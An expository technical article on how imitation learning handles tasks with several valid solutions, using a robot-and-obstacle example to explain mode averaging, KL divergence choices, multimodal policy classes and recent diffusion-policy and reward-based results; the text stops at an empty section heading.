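# Multiple Feasible Trajectories in Imitation Learning and How Reward Selects Among Them

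## Why demonstrations leave the choice of solution open

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from recordings of someone performing it, rather than from hand-written rules or trial and error against a score. Roboticists use it because people can often show what they cannot easily specify. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Developers of language models do much the same when they train a model on expert-written answers.

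Most tasks have more than one good solution, which causes problems for imitation learning. A person can pick up a cup by its handle or its rim. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that a mathematics question can have millions of valid solutions that differ only in how they are written. A demonstration shows which solution a person picked, but not why they picked it or whether another would have worked just as well.

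### A robot, an obstacle and three routes

In a small example, a robot has to cross a room to reach a goal at the other end. An obstacle blocks the straight line to the goal, extending from 0.5 m left of the line (−0.5 m) to 0.5 m right of it (+0.5 m). The robot counts as a point, so any route that passes outside that span is safe. Three routes matter here. The "midpoint" of each route is its sideways position as it passes the obstacle.

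| Route | Midpoint | Steps | Sharp turns | Passes close to a vase | Share of demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 m | 6 | 2 | yes | 60% |
| Right | +1 m | 8 | 2 | no | 40% |
| Gentle loop | +2 m | 10 | 0 | no | 0% |

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of someone or something performing the task. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps a robot's observations to an action or to probabilities over actions.

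A *reward function* assigns a number to states, actions or whole trajectories, and the *return* is the total reward over a trajectory. A grid-world exercise in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses a very simple reward of −1 for every state except the goal. Applied at each step in the obstacle room, that reward gives the left route a return of −6, the right route −8 and the loop −10. These returns leave out the discount factor that many formulations use to shrink later rewards. A *success condition* tests only whether a trajectory achieved the task, whatever route it took. All three routes pass the test "The robot reaches the goal without touching the obstacle."

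In imitation learning, the learner sees demonstrations but no reward. *Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to train a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from the observation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations.

### Why the average of two good routes is a bad one

Behaviour cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally and that the data reveal the correct action for any given state, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states. But at the start of the room, there are two correct actions.

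Suppose the policy looks at the scene from the starting point and outputs one number, *m*, the sideways position at which the robot should pass the obstacle. Training adjusts *m* to make the average squared distance from the demonstrations as small as possible. With 60% of them at −1 and 40% at +1, that average is

0.6(*m* + 1)² + 0.4(*m* − 1)².

Its derivative is 2*m* + 0.4, which is zero at *m* = −0.2. This is the mean of the demonstrators' actions, 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (+1). It lies inside the obstacle, so the robot drives into the obstacle.

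The training has worked correctly. The expression above equals (*m* + 0.2)² + 0.96, so the error is lowest, at 0.96, on the collision course, *m* = −0.2. Always going left has an error of 1.6, and always going right 2.4. A policy that crashes every time therefore has a lower training error than one that follows the majority safely round the obstacle. Neither a larger network nor more demonstrations in the same proportions would change this.

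A *mode* is one of several separate clusters of valid behaviour in the same situation. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) formally defines these clusters as a finite number of sets of expert actions for an observation, with a positive gap between any two sets. Averaging actions from two modes, usually called *mode averaging*, can produce an action that falls in the gap between them.

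Averaging need not be harmful. If a share *p* of demonstrators goes left, the mean is 1 − 2*p*, which lies within the obstacle only when *p* is between 25% and 75%. With 90% going left, the mean is −0.8 m, and the robot gets through at a spot where nobody drove. Datres and colleagues describe such successes as "fortuitous compatibility with the task constraints", which seems right, since nothing in the training steered the policy towards them. Training on absolute error instead would make the policy go left, because absolute error is lowest at the median, here −1 m. But at an even split, every midpoint from −1 to +1 m has the same absolute error, including those that end in a collision.

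Bishop (1994) showed the general result in *Mixture Density Networks*. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing squared error makes the network output the conditional average of the targets, which is the average of all the targets that occur with a given input. The proof splits the error, as in the example, into the squared distance from the conditional average and a variance that the network cannot reduce. Bishop also showed that minimizing squared error is equivalent to maximum likelihood if the targets are assumed to follow a single bell curve of fixed width around the network's output. A policy that outputs probabilities therefore avoids this averaging only if its distribution can have more than one peak.

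Bishop's main example was a flat robot arm with two links, of length 0.8 and 0.2. The two joint angles determine a single hand position. Controlling the arm requires the reverse calculation, from a desired hand position to joint angles, which is called *inverse kinematics*. For part of the arm's reach, this calculation has two solutions, one with the elbow up and one with the elbow down. Bishop trained ordinary networks of six different sizes on 1,000 random arm positions, and all six performed about equally badly. In the region with two solutions, they set the second joint to the average of elbow-up and elbow-down, which is a straight arm, so the hand ended up at the outer edge of its reach instead of at the target. The best of these networks had a root-mean-square positioning error of 0.0578, compared with 0.0053 for a network that output a mixture of two bell curves, with the robot using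 the more probable one. *Bayesian Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts* (2012) reports the same straight-arm failure of least squares on a two-link arm, and much smaller errors for a model that selects one of the two solutions.

The same effect appears in current work with cameras and much larger networks. *ODE Policy* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an obstacle that demonstrations pass on the left or the right. A deterministic policy averages the two paths and hits the obstacle. Datres and colleagues built four simulated navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes, where the policy had to choose all 60 moves from a single image received at the start. Plain regression produced the invalid average on all four tasks and never succeeded. They then recorded demonstrations of a surgical robot grasping tissue in two distinct ways. Regression again averaged the two and succeeded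 in 0% of attempts. Another of their policies, which had lost one of the grasps during training and used only the other, succeeded in 85%, which indicates that regression failed because it blended the grasps.

### Where several modes come from

Datres and colleagues name three sources of variation in demonstrations: experts with different styles, choices between equally good options, and factors that influenced the expert but are missing from the learner's observations. Any of these could produce the same 60:40 split in the obstacle room, but the learner should act differently in each case.

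Demonstrators may differ in style. Some may like short routes and always go left, while others are nervous about the vase and always go right. Each person is consistent, so the two modes appear only in the pooled recordings, and noting who was driving would be enough to separate them. Gao and colleagues list varying operator styles among the reasons that low error on demonstration data is a poor guide to whether a robot will finish the job.

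When two solutions are equally good, a demonstrator has no reason for the choice that could be recorded. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) compares this to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophers' story that stands between two equally attractive piles of hay and has no reason to start with either. Real demonstrators do pick one, but not always the same one. For *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026), researchers recorded a robot lifting a pot by its left handle in 20 demonstrations and by its right handle in another 20, and added 20 demonstrations that contained errors. Several existing methods for organising such data put the two good ways of lifting into separate clusters, just as they separated the faulty demonstrations. The paper's proposed method grouped the two good ways together. A distinct cluster may therefore be a second valid strategy or a repeated mistake, and its separation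 from the other data is not evidence for either.

Hidden factors are the most dangerous of the three. For example, the floor to the left of the obstacle might be wet on 40% of days. The demonstrators see the water and go right on those days, but the robot's camera does not detect it. The recordings again show 60% left and 40% right. A policy that picks a side at random in those proportions will drive onto the wet floor in 24% of runs (0.6 × 0.4). One that always takes the majority route will do so in 40%. Only the minority route is safe every day, but the recorded observations do not show this.

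Research on causal imitation learning studies this case. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes variables that only the expert observes and acts on, like the wet floor, from variables hidden from both expert and learner, which create misleading correlations in the data. A policy that uses past observations can sometimes infer the first kind. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an expert chooses its joint torques partly by the orientation of its torso. If the imitator cannot observe that orientation, its remaining observations may correlate with the expert's actions without causing them.

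The number of modes also depends on where the robot is along the route. Far from the obstacle, it may drive straight ahead whether it will later pass on the left or the right. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (2026) shows some similar states from which the demonstrated paths diverge and the current actions already form separate groups, and others from which the paths diverge later and the current actions still overlap. A count based on the next action alone would miss the later divergence. Once the robot has swung left, its observation makes the left route the obvious one to continue. The ambiguity is concentrated at the fork, where a blended action takes the robot to a place that no demonstration covers.

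### Three different ambiguities

Knowing where the modes came from would still leave open which behaviour the learner should copy, which reward explains that behaviour, and what counts as completing the task.

The behaviour to copy could be the 60:40 mixture, the left route every time, or the right route every time. If the demonstrators were indifferent, each is a reasonable reading of the recordings. The loop is not a reasonable reading because nobody drove it, even though it meets the success condition and avoids both the vase and the sharp turns.

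The demonstrations don't determine the reward either. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and passing close to the vase gives a further −2. The left and right routes then both have a return of −8, the loop has −10, and every demonstrator behaved optimally. If the only reward is instead 1 for arriving at the goal, every demonstrator still behaved optimally, but so would anyone who took the loop. The two rewards fit the recordings equally well, in the sense that every recorded route is optimal under both, but they differ on whether the loop, which no demonstrator took, is also optimal.

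The demonstrations are all successes, so they do not show where the boundary between success and failure lies. They do not show whether a robot that brushes the vase has succeeded, or whether ten steps would be too slow. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about a robot told to wash a cup. The robot may carry out every motion correctly and still leave the cup dirty, so cleanliness must be tested separately.

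Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three aims that correspond roughly to them: cloning the demonstrator, recovering the demonstrator's reward, and earning a reward as good as the demonstrator's. They show that the first and last differ using a trivial case with infinitely many questions, where every answer is correct. Any policy then earns full reward without seeing a demonstration, but no number of demonstrations is enough to match how a particular demonstrator distributes their answers, because that person's habits are still unknown for almost every new question.

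There are four main views of what a learner should do. It can reproduce all the demonstrated solutions, using a policy whose output can have several peaks, commit to one of them, infer the reward behind the demonstrations and act on that, or optimise a success condition its designers specify. The views differ on whether real demonstrations contain distinct strategies at all. Jia and colleagues think that clearly distinct actions occur in only a small part of robot tasks. The views also differ on what picks a solution when all the correct ones earn the same reward, and on whether a success condition captures what people want. All four need a way to measure whether a policy achieves the task, separate from how closely it resembles the demonstrations.

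## Reproducing every way the task was shown

When a task has several good solutions, a policy can learn them all, in the proportions in which people demonstrated them. In the obstacle room, such a policy goes left in 60% of runs and right in 40%. *Deep Generative Models in Robotics* (Urain, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2024) describes behaviour cloning this way. The policy is trained to estimate a probability distribution, with the aim of making its actions indistinguishable from the demonstrator's.

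The best argument for this approach is that it works without knowing what the demonstrators wanted. Their routes took 6.8 steps on average and passed close to the vase in 60% of runs. A policy with the same distribution of trajectories has the same two averages, and the same average return under any other reward, including one nobody has written down. A policy that always goes left needs only 6 steps but passes close to the vase every time. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a step matters compared with the vase, which the recordings don't show. However, a perfect copy does no better than the demonstrators on average, and repeats their mistakes as often as they made them.

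### Why leaving out a route is so costly

*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the demonstrator takes trajectory *x* with probability *p*(*x*) and the learner takes it with probability *q*(*x*), the divergence from demonstrator to learner is

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)],

where the sum runs over all trajectories. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping *p* and *q* generally gives a different number, so the order matters. The version above, weighted by what the demonstrator does, is the *forward KL*.

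Behaviour cloning can minimise the forward KL without computing it. *Maximum likelihood* training picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest average log-probability. As demonstrations accumulate, that average approaches Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*). The forward KL is Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) minus this quantity, and the first term does not depend on the policy. Raising the average log-probability therefore lowers the forward KL by the same amount.

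The values for a few policies in the obstacle room, with natural logarithms, show what this objective favours.

| Left | Right | Into the obstacle | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 99% | 1% | 0% | 1.18 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite |

When a demonstrator sometimes goes left and sometimes right, a policy that takes both routes but crashes in half its runs scores better under forward KL divergence than one that always goes left and never crashes. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) explains that forward KL becomes infinite when the learner gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does, but has no explicit penalty for doing things the demonstrator never does. Crashes count against the policy only because they take probability away from the demonstrated routes.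 Reverse KL, which swaps the two distributions, becomes infinite when the learner does something the demonstrator never does, but has no explicit penalty for leaving out a demonstrated route.

This is a serious defect if the policy can represent only one peak. The single bell curve with the highest likelihood on the 60:40 data is centred at −0.2 m with a standard deviation of 0.98 m, and about 38% of its midpoints fall inside the obstacle. A policy that can represent both routes does not have to compromise between them, because it can reach a divergence of zero. The case for matching the whole distribution therefore depends on the policy being flexible enough to do it.

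### How a policy can hold several routes

A *mixture* policy outputs several bell curves and a weight for each. In the obstacle room, it could output one curve centred on −1 m with weight 0.6 and another centred on +1 m with weight 0.4. To act, it picks a curve at random according to the weights and draws a midpoint from it. Bishop's robot arm used a mixture of this kind. The designer has to choose the number of curves in advance, which is awkward when nobody knows how many ways the task can be done.

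Another option is to cut the range of actions into *discrete bins*. With midpoints from −2.5 m to +2.5 m split into 50 bins of 10 cm, the network could output a probability for each bin, so its distribution could have many peaks. This is harder when actions have many dimensions, since ten bins for each of seven joints make ten million combinations. Policies modelled on GPT-style language models avoid listing every combination by predicting one number at a time, each conditional on those before it.

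A *latent-variable* policy has an extra random input, *z*, which represents what the observation doesn't determine about the action. A common type, the *variational autoencoder*, trains two networks together. The encoder takes a demonstrated action and outputs a bell curve over values of *z*. The decoder takes a *z* drawn from that curve, along with the observation, and is trained to reconstruct the action. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus the KL divergence between the encoder's curve and a standard bell curve centred on zero. The second term is needed because the robot has no demonstrated action to encode when it runs the policy, so it draws *z* from the standard curve instead. A decoder that turned every *z* below 0.25 into the left route and every other *z* into the right one would reproduce the 60:40 split, since about 60% of a standard bell curve lies below 0.25.

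*Diffusion* policies turn noise into an action gradually. Training takes a demonstrated action and corrupts it:

noisy action = *s* × action + √(1 − *s*²) × noise.

Here *s* is close to 1 for light corruption and close to 0 for heavy corruption. The network takes the noisy action, the corruption level and the observation, and learns to predict the noise, which amounts to predicting the clean action. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise until an action remains. Different starting noise can lead to different routes.

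The network trains on squared error, so its best prediction is again an average, but now over the actions that could have produced the noisy input. Suppose the noisy midpoint is +0.3 m. With *s* = 0.1, the input gives almost no information about the original route, and the best prediction of the clean midpoint is −0.17 m, inside the obstacle. With *s* = 0.9, the same input almost certainly came from the right route, and the best prediction is +0.84 m. Averaging when the noise is high does no harm as long as the prediction splits into left and right as the noise falls.

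*Flow* policies are similar, but their network predicts a velocity. Each training step picks a point on the line between a noise sample and a demonstrated action, and the network learns which way to move from there. To generate an action, the robot starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities. Both diffusion and flow policies usually generate an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, instead of a single action.

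### A guarantee that does not mention the reward

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed how much return a policy loses by learning from a limited number of demonstrations in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They assume that the learner searches a class of *N* policies that includes the demonstrator's. Maximum likelihood then finds a policy whose distribution over whole trajectories approaches the demonstrator's, with an error that shrinks as log *N* / *m* for *m* demonstrations. If the demonstrations are optimal, the loss of return shrinks at the same rate.

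Joshi and colleagues give a version with explicit constants for tasks in which the policy produces a complete answer at once and the reward lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected reward falls short of an optimal demonstrator's by no more than

6 log(2*N*/δ) / *m*.

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.01, or one percentage point of success rate. Squaring the number of candidates to a trillion raises it only to 0.019. The bound holds for every reward under which the demonstrator is optimal, and the learner does not need to know which reward is the true one.

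The bound above relies on optimality. For an arbitrary reward, the corresponding bound is its square root, about 0.10 in the example. Foster and colleagues also found a slower rate for demonstrators who act randomly, which includes any demonstrator with several modes. But the slow term in their bound depends on how much the value of the demonstrator's actions varies from one random choice to the next. If the only reward is for reaching the goal, left and right have equal value, so the variation is zero and the fast rate returns, apart from a logarithmic factor. Random choice between equally good routes is therefore much less of a problem than random choice between good and bad ones.

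The analysis also weakened an old objection to behaviour cloning, that an early mistake can take the robot somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes more mistakes. Earlier bounds grew with the length of the task for this reason. Foster and colleagues removed that growth by comparing whole trajectories. Their result applies to policies that use the same parameters at every step, provided the total reward has a fixed range.

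The weak point is the assumption about the class. Joshi and colleagues object that it requires a model of how particular students write out their solutions, when a model of what makes a solution correct would be enough. They show that maximum likelihood can fail when only a model of correctness is available. The number *N* can also be enormous. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2^(32 million) settings, and with this crude count, the bound gives no guarantee until there are more than 130 million demonstrations. The assumption also fails if the demonstrators saw something the robot cannot see, such as the wet floor.

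### What the spare routes are for

A robot that needs only one path might still benefit from learning several. *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (Freymuth, Becker and Neumann, 2021) illustrates this with a path-planning task that has several efficient paths. Committing to one path works but is inflexible, while a reward that preserves several still leads to good solutions when some are blocked.

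Suppose someone parks a trolley across the left route in the obstacle room. Although the policy has also learned the right-hand route, it will still go left in 60% of runs if it does not react to the trolley, so the robot also needs a checker that discards blocked routes. If the robot draws ten candidate routes from the policy, the chance that all ten go left is only 0.6%. If the policy always went left, every candidate would be blocked, however many the robot drew.

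*Best-of-N* sampling, which is also common with language models, draws *N* candidates and keeps the one a checker rates highest. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that such methods succeed if and only if the model has good *coverage*, meaning it puts enough probability on high-quality responses. It also shows that maximum likelihood training implicitly improves coverage, which is a point in favour of the forward KL.

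Reinforcement learning after imitation has the same requirement. It makes actions more likely when they have earned reward, so it learns little about actions that the policy almost never tries. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this by rewarding models for producing a particular quotation. When the reward was sparse, models that initially gave the quotation too little probability failed to learn it. A policy with a single peak can also explore poorly. In *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent started midway between symmetric goals. With a bell-curve policy, the pulls towards opposite goals cancelled out and the agent hardly moved, whereas with a diffusion policy it set off towards different goals.

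*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as covering the demonstrator's actions with parameter γ if, in every state, it gives each action at least γ times the probability that the demonstrator gives it. The policy then needs about 1/γ times as many samples as the demonstrator to produce a given action. If γ is zero, some of the demonstrator's actions may never appear.

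Standard behaviour cloning can provably leave γ at zero, because maximum likelihood need not give any probability to actions missing from the demonstrations. If 10% of demonstrators go right and there are five demonstrations, there is a 59% chance that none of them goes right. The best fit then gives the right route zero probability, and practising with that policy will never reveal it. One remedy mixes in a second policy that allows for uncertainty about the demonstrator. With *A* possible actions, this second policy gives an action seen *k* times in *n* visits to a state the probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + *A*). With two actions and five visits, the unseen right route gets 1/7. As data accumulate, these probabilities approach the observed proportions. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere would also cover the missing action, but it would worsen behaviour in states where the data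 are already clear.

### When diffusion policies lose a route

Diffusion policies can represent several modes, but they do not necessarily learn them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, tested this on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. They started the block exactly 180° from its target, so that turning it clockwise or anticlockwise was equally good. The demonstrations were split 43% to 57% between the two directions, but during training the researchers paired each one with its mirror image, which made every batch exactly even.

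Ten policies trained from different random seeds each ran 50 times. On average, a policy turned the block in its preferred direction in 97.6% of runs, and eight of the ten never used the other direction. The preferred direction varied between seeds, so the task itself did not favour either one.

To test whether the diffusion method caused the loss of modes, Zhang and colleagues built a denoiser without training a network. They calculated its predictions directly from the expert action chunks for the same observation. With the same sampling procedure, this *analytical denoiser* produced both directions about equally often. Its outputs from 256 noise samples matched 174 different expert chunks. The trained networks' outputs matched an average of 2.6, and three of the ten networks matched only one. Step-by-step denoising can therefore preserve both modes, and this loss comes from what the network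 learns.

Their explanation is that standard training pairs each action chunk with random noise, so the noise carries no information about the direction. Robot actions have fewer dimensions than images, and the chunks for the two directions lie close together, so their noisy versions overlap over a wide range of noise levels. In the overlap, the network has to learn an average that splits at the right moment, like the shift from −0.17 m to +0.84 m in the obstacle room. If it learns that split too weakly, small random variations in training push the average towards one direction, and nearly all starting noise then leads to that direction.

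This explanation predicts that a collapsed network should hardly respond when its noisy input moves from one direction towards the other. Zhang and colleagues measured the response at the noise level where the modes begin to separate and found 4.29 for the analytical denoiser and 0.24 for the trained networks. These values fit the explanation well, but a collapsed network responds weakly almost by definition, so the results of changing the pairing are stronger evidence.

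*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* draws the same random noise as before but chooses which noise sample goes with which action. In each batch, the Hungarian matching algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total distance between actions and noise. In the obstacle room, lower noise values would tend to go with left routes and higher ones with right routes. The method needs no labels for the modes and doesn't change the network or how it generates actions. The response rose from 0.24 to 1.93.

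The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks and two tasks with a real humanoid robot. Each task had two or four equally good modes, such as using one arm or the other, and the demonstrations were split almost evenly among them. The table lists the modes' shares in the standard policy's order of preference. Performance is the success rate, except for Push-T, where it is how much of the target the block covers.

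| Task | Share of runs per mode, standard (%) | Share of runs per mode, Immiscible (%) | Performance, standard → Immiscible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97.6 / 2.4 | 65.0 / 35.0 | 95.2 → 95.4 |
| Stack Blocks | 96.7 / 3.3 | 80.0 / 20.0 | 96.7 → 96.7 |
| Place Bread | 95.6 / 4.4 | 66.7 / 33.3 | 100 → 97.8 |
| Place Shoe | 37.8 / 37.8 / 24.4 / 0 | 24.9 / 29.7 / 29.4 / 16.0 | 100 → 93.3 |
| Rotate QR Code | 57.8 / 35.6 / 6.7 / 0 | 44.4 / 17.8 / 26.7 / 11.1 | 86.7 → 73.3 |
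| Fruit-to-Plate (real robot) | 100 / 0 | 50 / 50 | 75 → 60 |
| Can-to-Bin (real robot) | 100 / 0 | 50 / 50 | 100 → 90 |

The behaviour became more varied on every task, but success fell on five of the seven, partly because the recovered modes were less reliable. On Rotate QR Code, the mode that the standard policy had lost succeeded in only 40% of attempts, compared with 85% for the most common one. The evidence is weaker outside Push-T, because the other simulated tasks had at most three training seeds and the real-robot tasks had one. The fall from 75% to 60% on Fruit-to-Plate is a difference of three runs in 20.

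The timing of the switch to matched noise also matters. The method starts with ordinary training and switches once performance reaches 60%, provided every mode still appears. On Push-T, matching from the start gave a similar balance but reduced target coverage to 90.3%. When the switch came at epoch 100 instead of 50, the preferred direction's share rose to 77.3%.

### Data that record one choice at a time

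Zhang and colleagues made sure the training data included both directions. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary datasets often don't show a choice between actions. Researchers usually record complete episodes and move a *sliding window* along them, pairing what the robot has just observed with what the demonstrator did next. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so each observation appears with only one action.

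Such data could come from a demonstrator who chooses freely between left and right, or from one who always does the same thing in the same situation but switches sides in response to tiny changes in the image. A diffusion policy with enough capacity and training tends to memorise the single action stored with each observation, so it behaves like the second demonstrator. Changing how training pairs actions with noise would not add the missing alternatives to the data.

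Chew Chia and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with 16-dimensional observations and four valid modes. They kept the dataset at 1,000 observation–action pairs and varied how many actions they recorded for each observation. With one action each, the policy produced a single mode at each training observation, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 barely increased the number of modes found. With 100 actions for each of ten observations, the policy spread its actions evenly over all four modes. The problem is sparse data, because with 100,000 pairs even the policy trained on one action per observation learned the full distribution by generalising from neighbouring observations.

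In their remedy, *vine sampling*, the researchers pick random moments in an episode, query the demonstrator ten times from the same state, and store all ten answers. They compared this with the sliding window on a simulated two-dimensional task in which a robot arm unloads four boxes from a truck. The demonstrator was a motion planner that chose randomly between boxes and ways of grasping them. Each dataset contained 370,000 samples from the same 2,000 starting arrangements.

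At one test state with four possible grasps, ten samples from the vine policy reached three of them, while ten from the sliding-window policy all approached the same one. Across the test set, the vine policy's actions were closer to the demonstrator's distribution. When a best-of-10 search chose its actions, its success rate and unloading speed were also much better, and the sliding-window policy remained well behind even with 100 candidates. The researchers then repeatedly retrained each policy on the results of its own searches. The vine policy became faster, while the sliding-window policy succeeded more often but barely got faster.

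Adding variety afterwards worked less well. Adding random noise to the policy's reading of the image brought the success rate under search close to the vine policy's, but unloading was slower. The method of Wagenmaker and colleagues widened the distribution only slightly, and without search its policy succeeded far less often than the sliding-window one. Chew Chia and colleagues did not tune that method's main settings for the task, so the comparison may understate its performance. Still, adding noise around a recorded grasp is a poor substitute for a different grasp that the demonstrator might have chosen.

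Vine sampling took 55 seconds to collect an episode on a 96-core machine, compared with 1.8 seconds for the sliding window. It also needs a demonstrator that can be queried repeatedly from the same state. A motion planner can do this without moving the robot or any objects, but a person steering a robot would need the scene reset after each attempt, which in practice means working in simulation. All the experiments were simulated, and the search used the simulator to evaluate its candidates. It is an open question whether the large models now trained on robot data from many sources are still in the sparse regime, where vine sampling helps.

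## Committing to one correct solution

A robot crossing a room needs one safe route, and knowing how often people drove the other route doesn't make the crossing safer. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that a language model attempting an International Mathematical Olympiad problem needs one fully correct solution, in any style. They cite Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, who advised against solving a more general problem on the way to the one at hand. Here, the more general problem is reproducing everything a demonstrator might do.

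### Penalising what the demonstrator would not do

Ke and colleagues argue that in many tasks it is enough to imitate any one of the demonstrated modes, and that common methods fail because they minimise the wrong distance from the demonstrator. They study a family of distances called *f-divergences*,

D(*p*, *q*) = Σ *q*(*x*) *f*(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)),

where *p* is the demonstrator's distribution, *q* is the learner's and *f* is a convex function. With *f*(*u*) = *u* log *u*, this is the forward KL, which behaviour cloning minimises. With *f*(*u*) = −log *u*, it is the reverse KL,

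KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*x*) log [*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)].

Each term now carries the weight of what the learner does, so a route it never takes adds nothing.

To keep both versions finite, suppose that 59% of demonstrators go left, 1% hit the obstacle and 40% go right. The table compares two learners.

| Learner | Left | Into the obstacle | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.48 | 1.19 |
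| Committed | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.18 | 0.46 |

The spread-out learner has the lower forward KL, even though it crashes in 40% of its runs. The committed learner's largest term is 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.01) = 1.48, because the demonstrators go right 40 times as often as it does. In the reverse KL, the spread-out learner has a term of the same size, because it drives into the obstacle 40 times as often as the demonstrators do.

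Ke and colleagues present this as a choice of how to fail when no available policy can match the demonstrator. A policy flexible enough to copy the 59:1:40 split exactly would score zero on both measures. Reverse KL therefore keeps the penalty for committing to one route low, but doesn't require commitment. If the demonstrators split 60:40 between left and right and never crash, always going left has a reverse KL of 0.51 and always going right 0.92, but a 90:10 mix of left and right has only 0.23. The penalty for committing depends on how often the demonstrators took the chosen route, regardless of whether it was the better one.

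In the simplest test, an expert chose equally often between actions *a* and *b* and never chose *c*. The learner could always pick *a*, always pick *b*, or mix all three. When the divergences were calculated exactly, reverse KL was lowest for always picking *a* or always picking *b*, unless the noise in the actions was high. Forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence were lowest for the mixture. Jensen–Shannon is a symmetric measure that GAIL, a popular method, minimises by training a policy until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the expert's. A three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre square gave the same pattern.

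Reverse KL is harder to use in practice than forward KL, which needs only the recordings. It depends on how likely the demonstrator would have been to do whatever the learner just did, and the recordings may contain no example of that. Ke and colleagues estimate this with a classifier trained on the demonstrations and the learner's own rollouts. They acknowledge that a good estimate may need exponentially many samples and no finite sample gives a useful upper limit on the divergence without further assumptions.

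Their larger experiments, on simulated walking and reaching, don't test the argument about modes. The experts were trained policies with a single mode, and training got stuck until the researchers mixed in some of the true reward, with a weight of 0.2. In the same year, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, separated the effect of the KL's direction from the effect of matching the states visited. Behaviour cloning matches the expert's actions in the states the expert visited, whereas adversarial methods also match which states the learner visits. They showed that the adversarial method AIRL minimises reverse KL, and they built a forward-KL version of it. With four demonstrations on a simulated four-legged robot, behaviour cloning earned a return of 82, AIRL 6,024 and the forward-KL version 6,607. Matching the states visited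 therefore accounts for most of the gain on these tasks. Ghasemipour and colleagues left open whether reverse KL helps when experts have several modes, so the direct evidence that it does comes from Ke and colleagues' toy problems.

### A list of rewards instead of a list of demonstrators

Joshi and colleagues abandon distribution matching. They allow the demonstrator to be anyone, whereas the guarantee for behaviour cloning assumes that the demonstrator is one of *N* candidate policies. They assume that the learner has a finite list, *R*, of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. In the obstacle room, the list might include "any safe route is acceptable" and "only routes that keep away from the vase are acceptable".

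If the demonstrator is optimal, assuming a small set of possible rewards is a weaker assumption than assuming a small set of candidate policies. Each of the *N* candidate policies can be turned into a reward that is 1 for anything the policy ever does and 0 for everything else, which gives at most *N* rewards. An optimal demonstrator does only correct things, so a learner that scores well on the reward built from the demonstrator's policy also scores well on the true one.

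The conversion doesn't work in the other direction. The single reward "any safe route" fits a demonstrator who splits their runs among the three routes in any proportions, and those proportions can differ from room to room. Even if demonstrators always chose evenly among some subset of the routes, each room would have seven possible subsets, and 100 rooms would allow more than 10⁸⁴ policies.

### How maximum likelihood can fail

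Maximum likelihood can fail even with a list of only two rewards. Joshi and colleagues prove this for two natural ways of turning a list of rewards into a class of policies.

The first way allows every policy whose answers are all correct under at least one reward on the list. In their example, the possible answers are 0 and 1. One reward accepts only 0, and the other accepts both. If the first reward is the true one, every demonstration answers 0, which both rewards accept. Maximum likelihood then determines what the policy does on questions in the training data, but not on new ones. A policy that answers 0 to the training questions and 1 to every new question has the same likelihood as one that always answers 0. If nearly all test questions are new, the policy that answers 1 to them is nearly always wrong, however many demonstrations there were. This theorem is about the worst of several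 tied policies, though, and a neural network trained only on zeros would probably keep answering 0.

The second way removes the ties by giving each reward one policy, which chooses evenly among the answers that reward accepts. Maximum likelihood can still fail. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers, of which the true reward accepts 11 and a false reward accepts 10. The demonstrator always gives the one answer that both accept. The policy for the true reward gives this answer with probability 1/11, and the policy for the false reward gives it with probability 1/10. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false reward, and the learner is right one time in ten. More demonstrations strengthen the preference for the false reward. The likelihood favours whichever reward accepts fewer answers, although the demonstrator's repetition of one answer is not evidence of how many others are correct.

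### Learning without being told about mistakes

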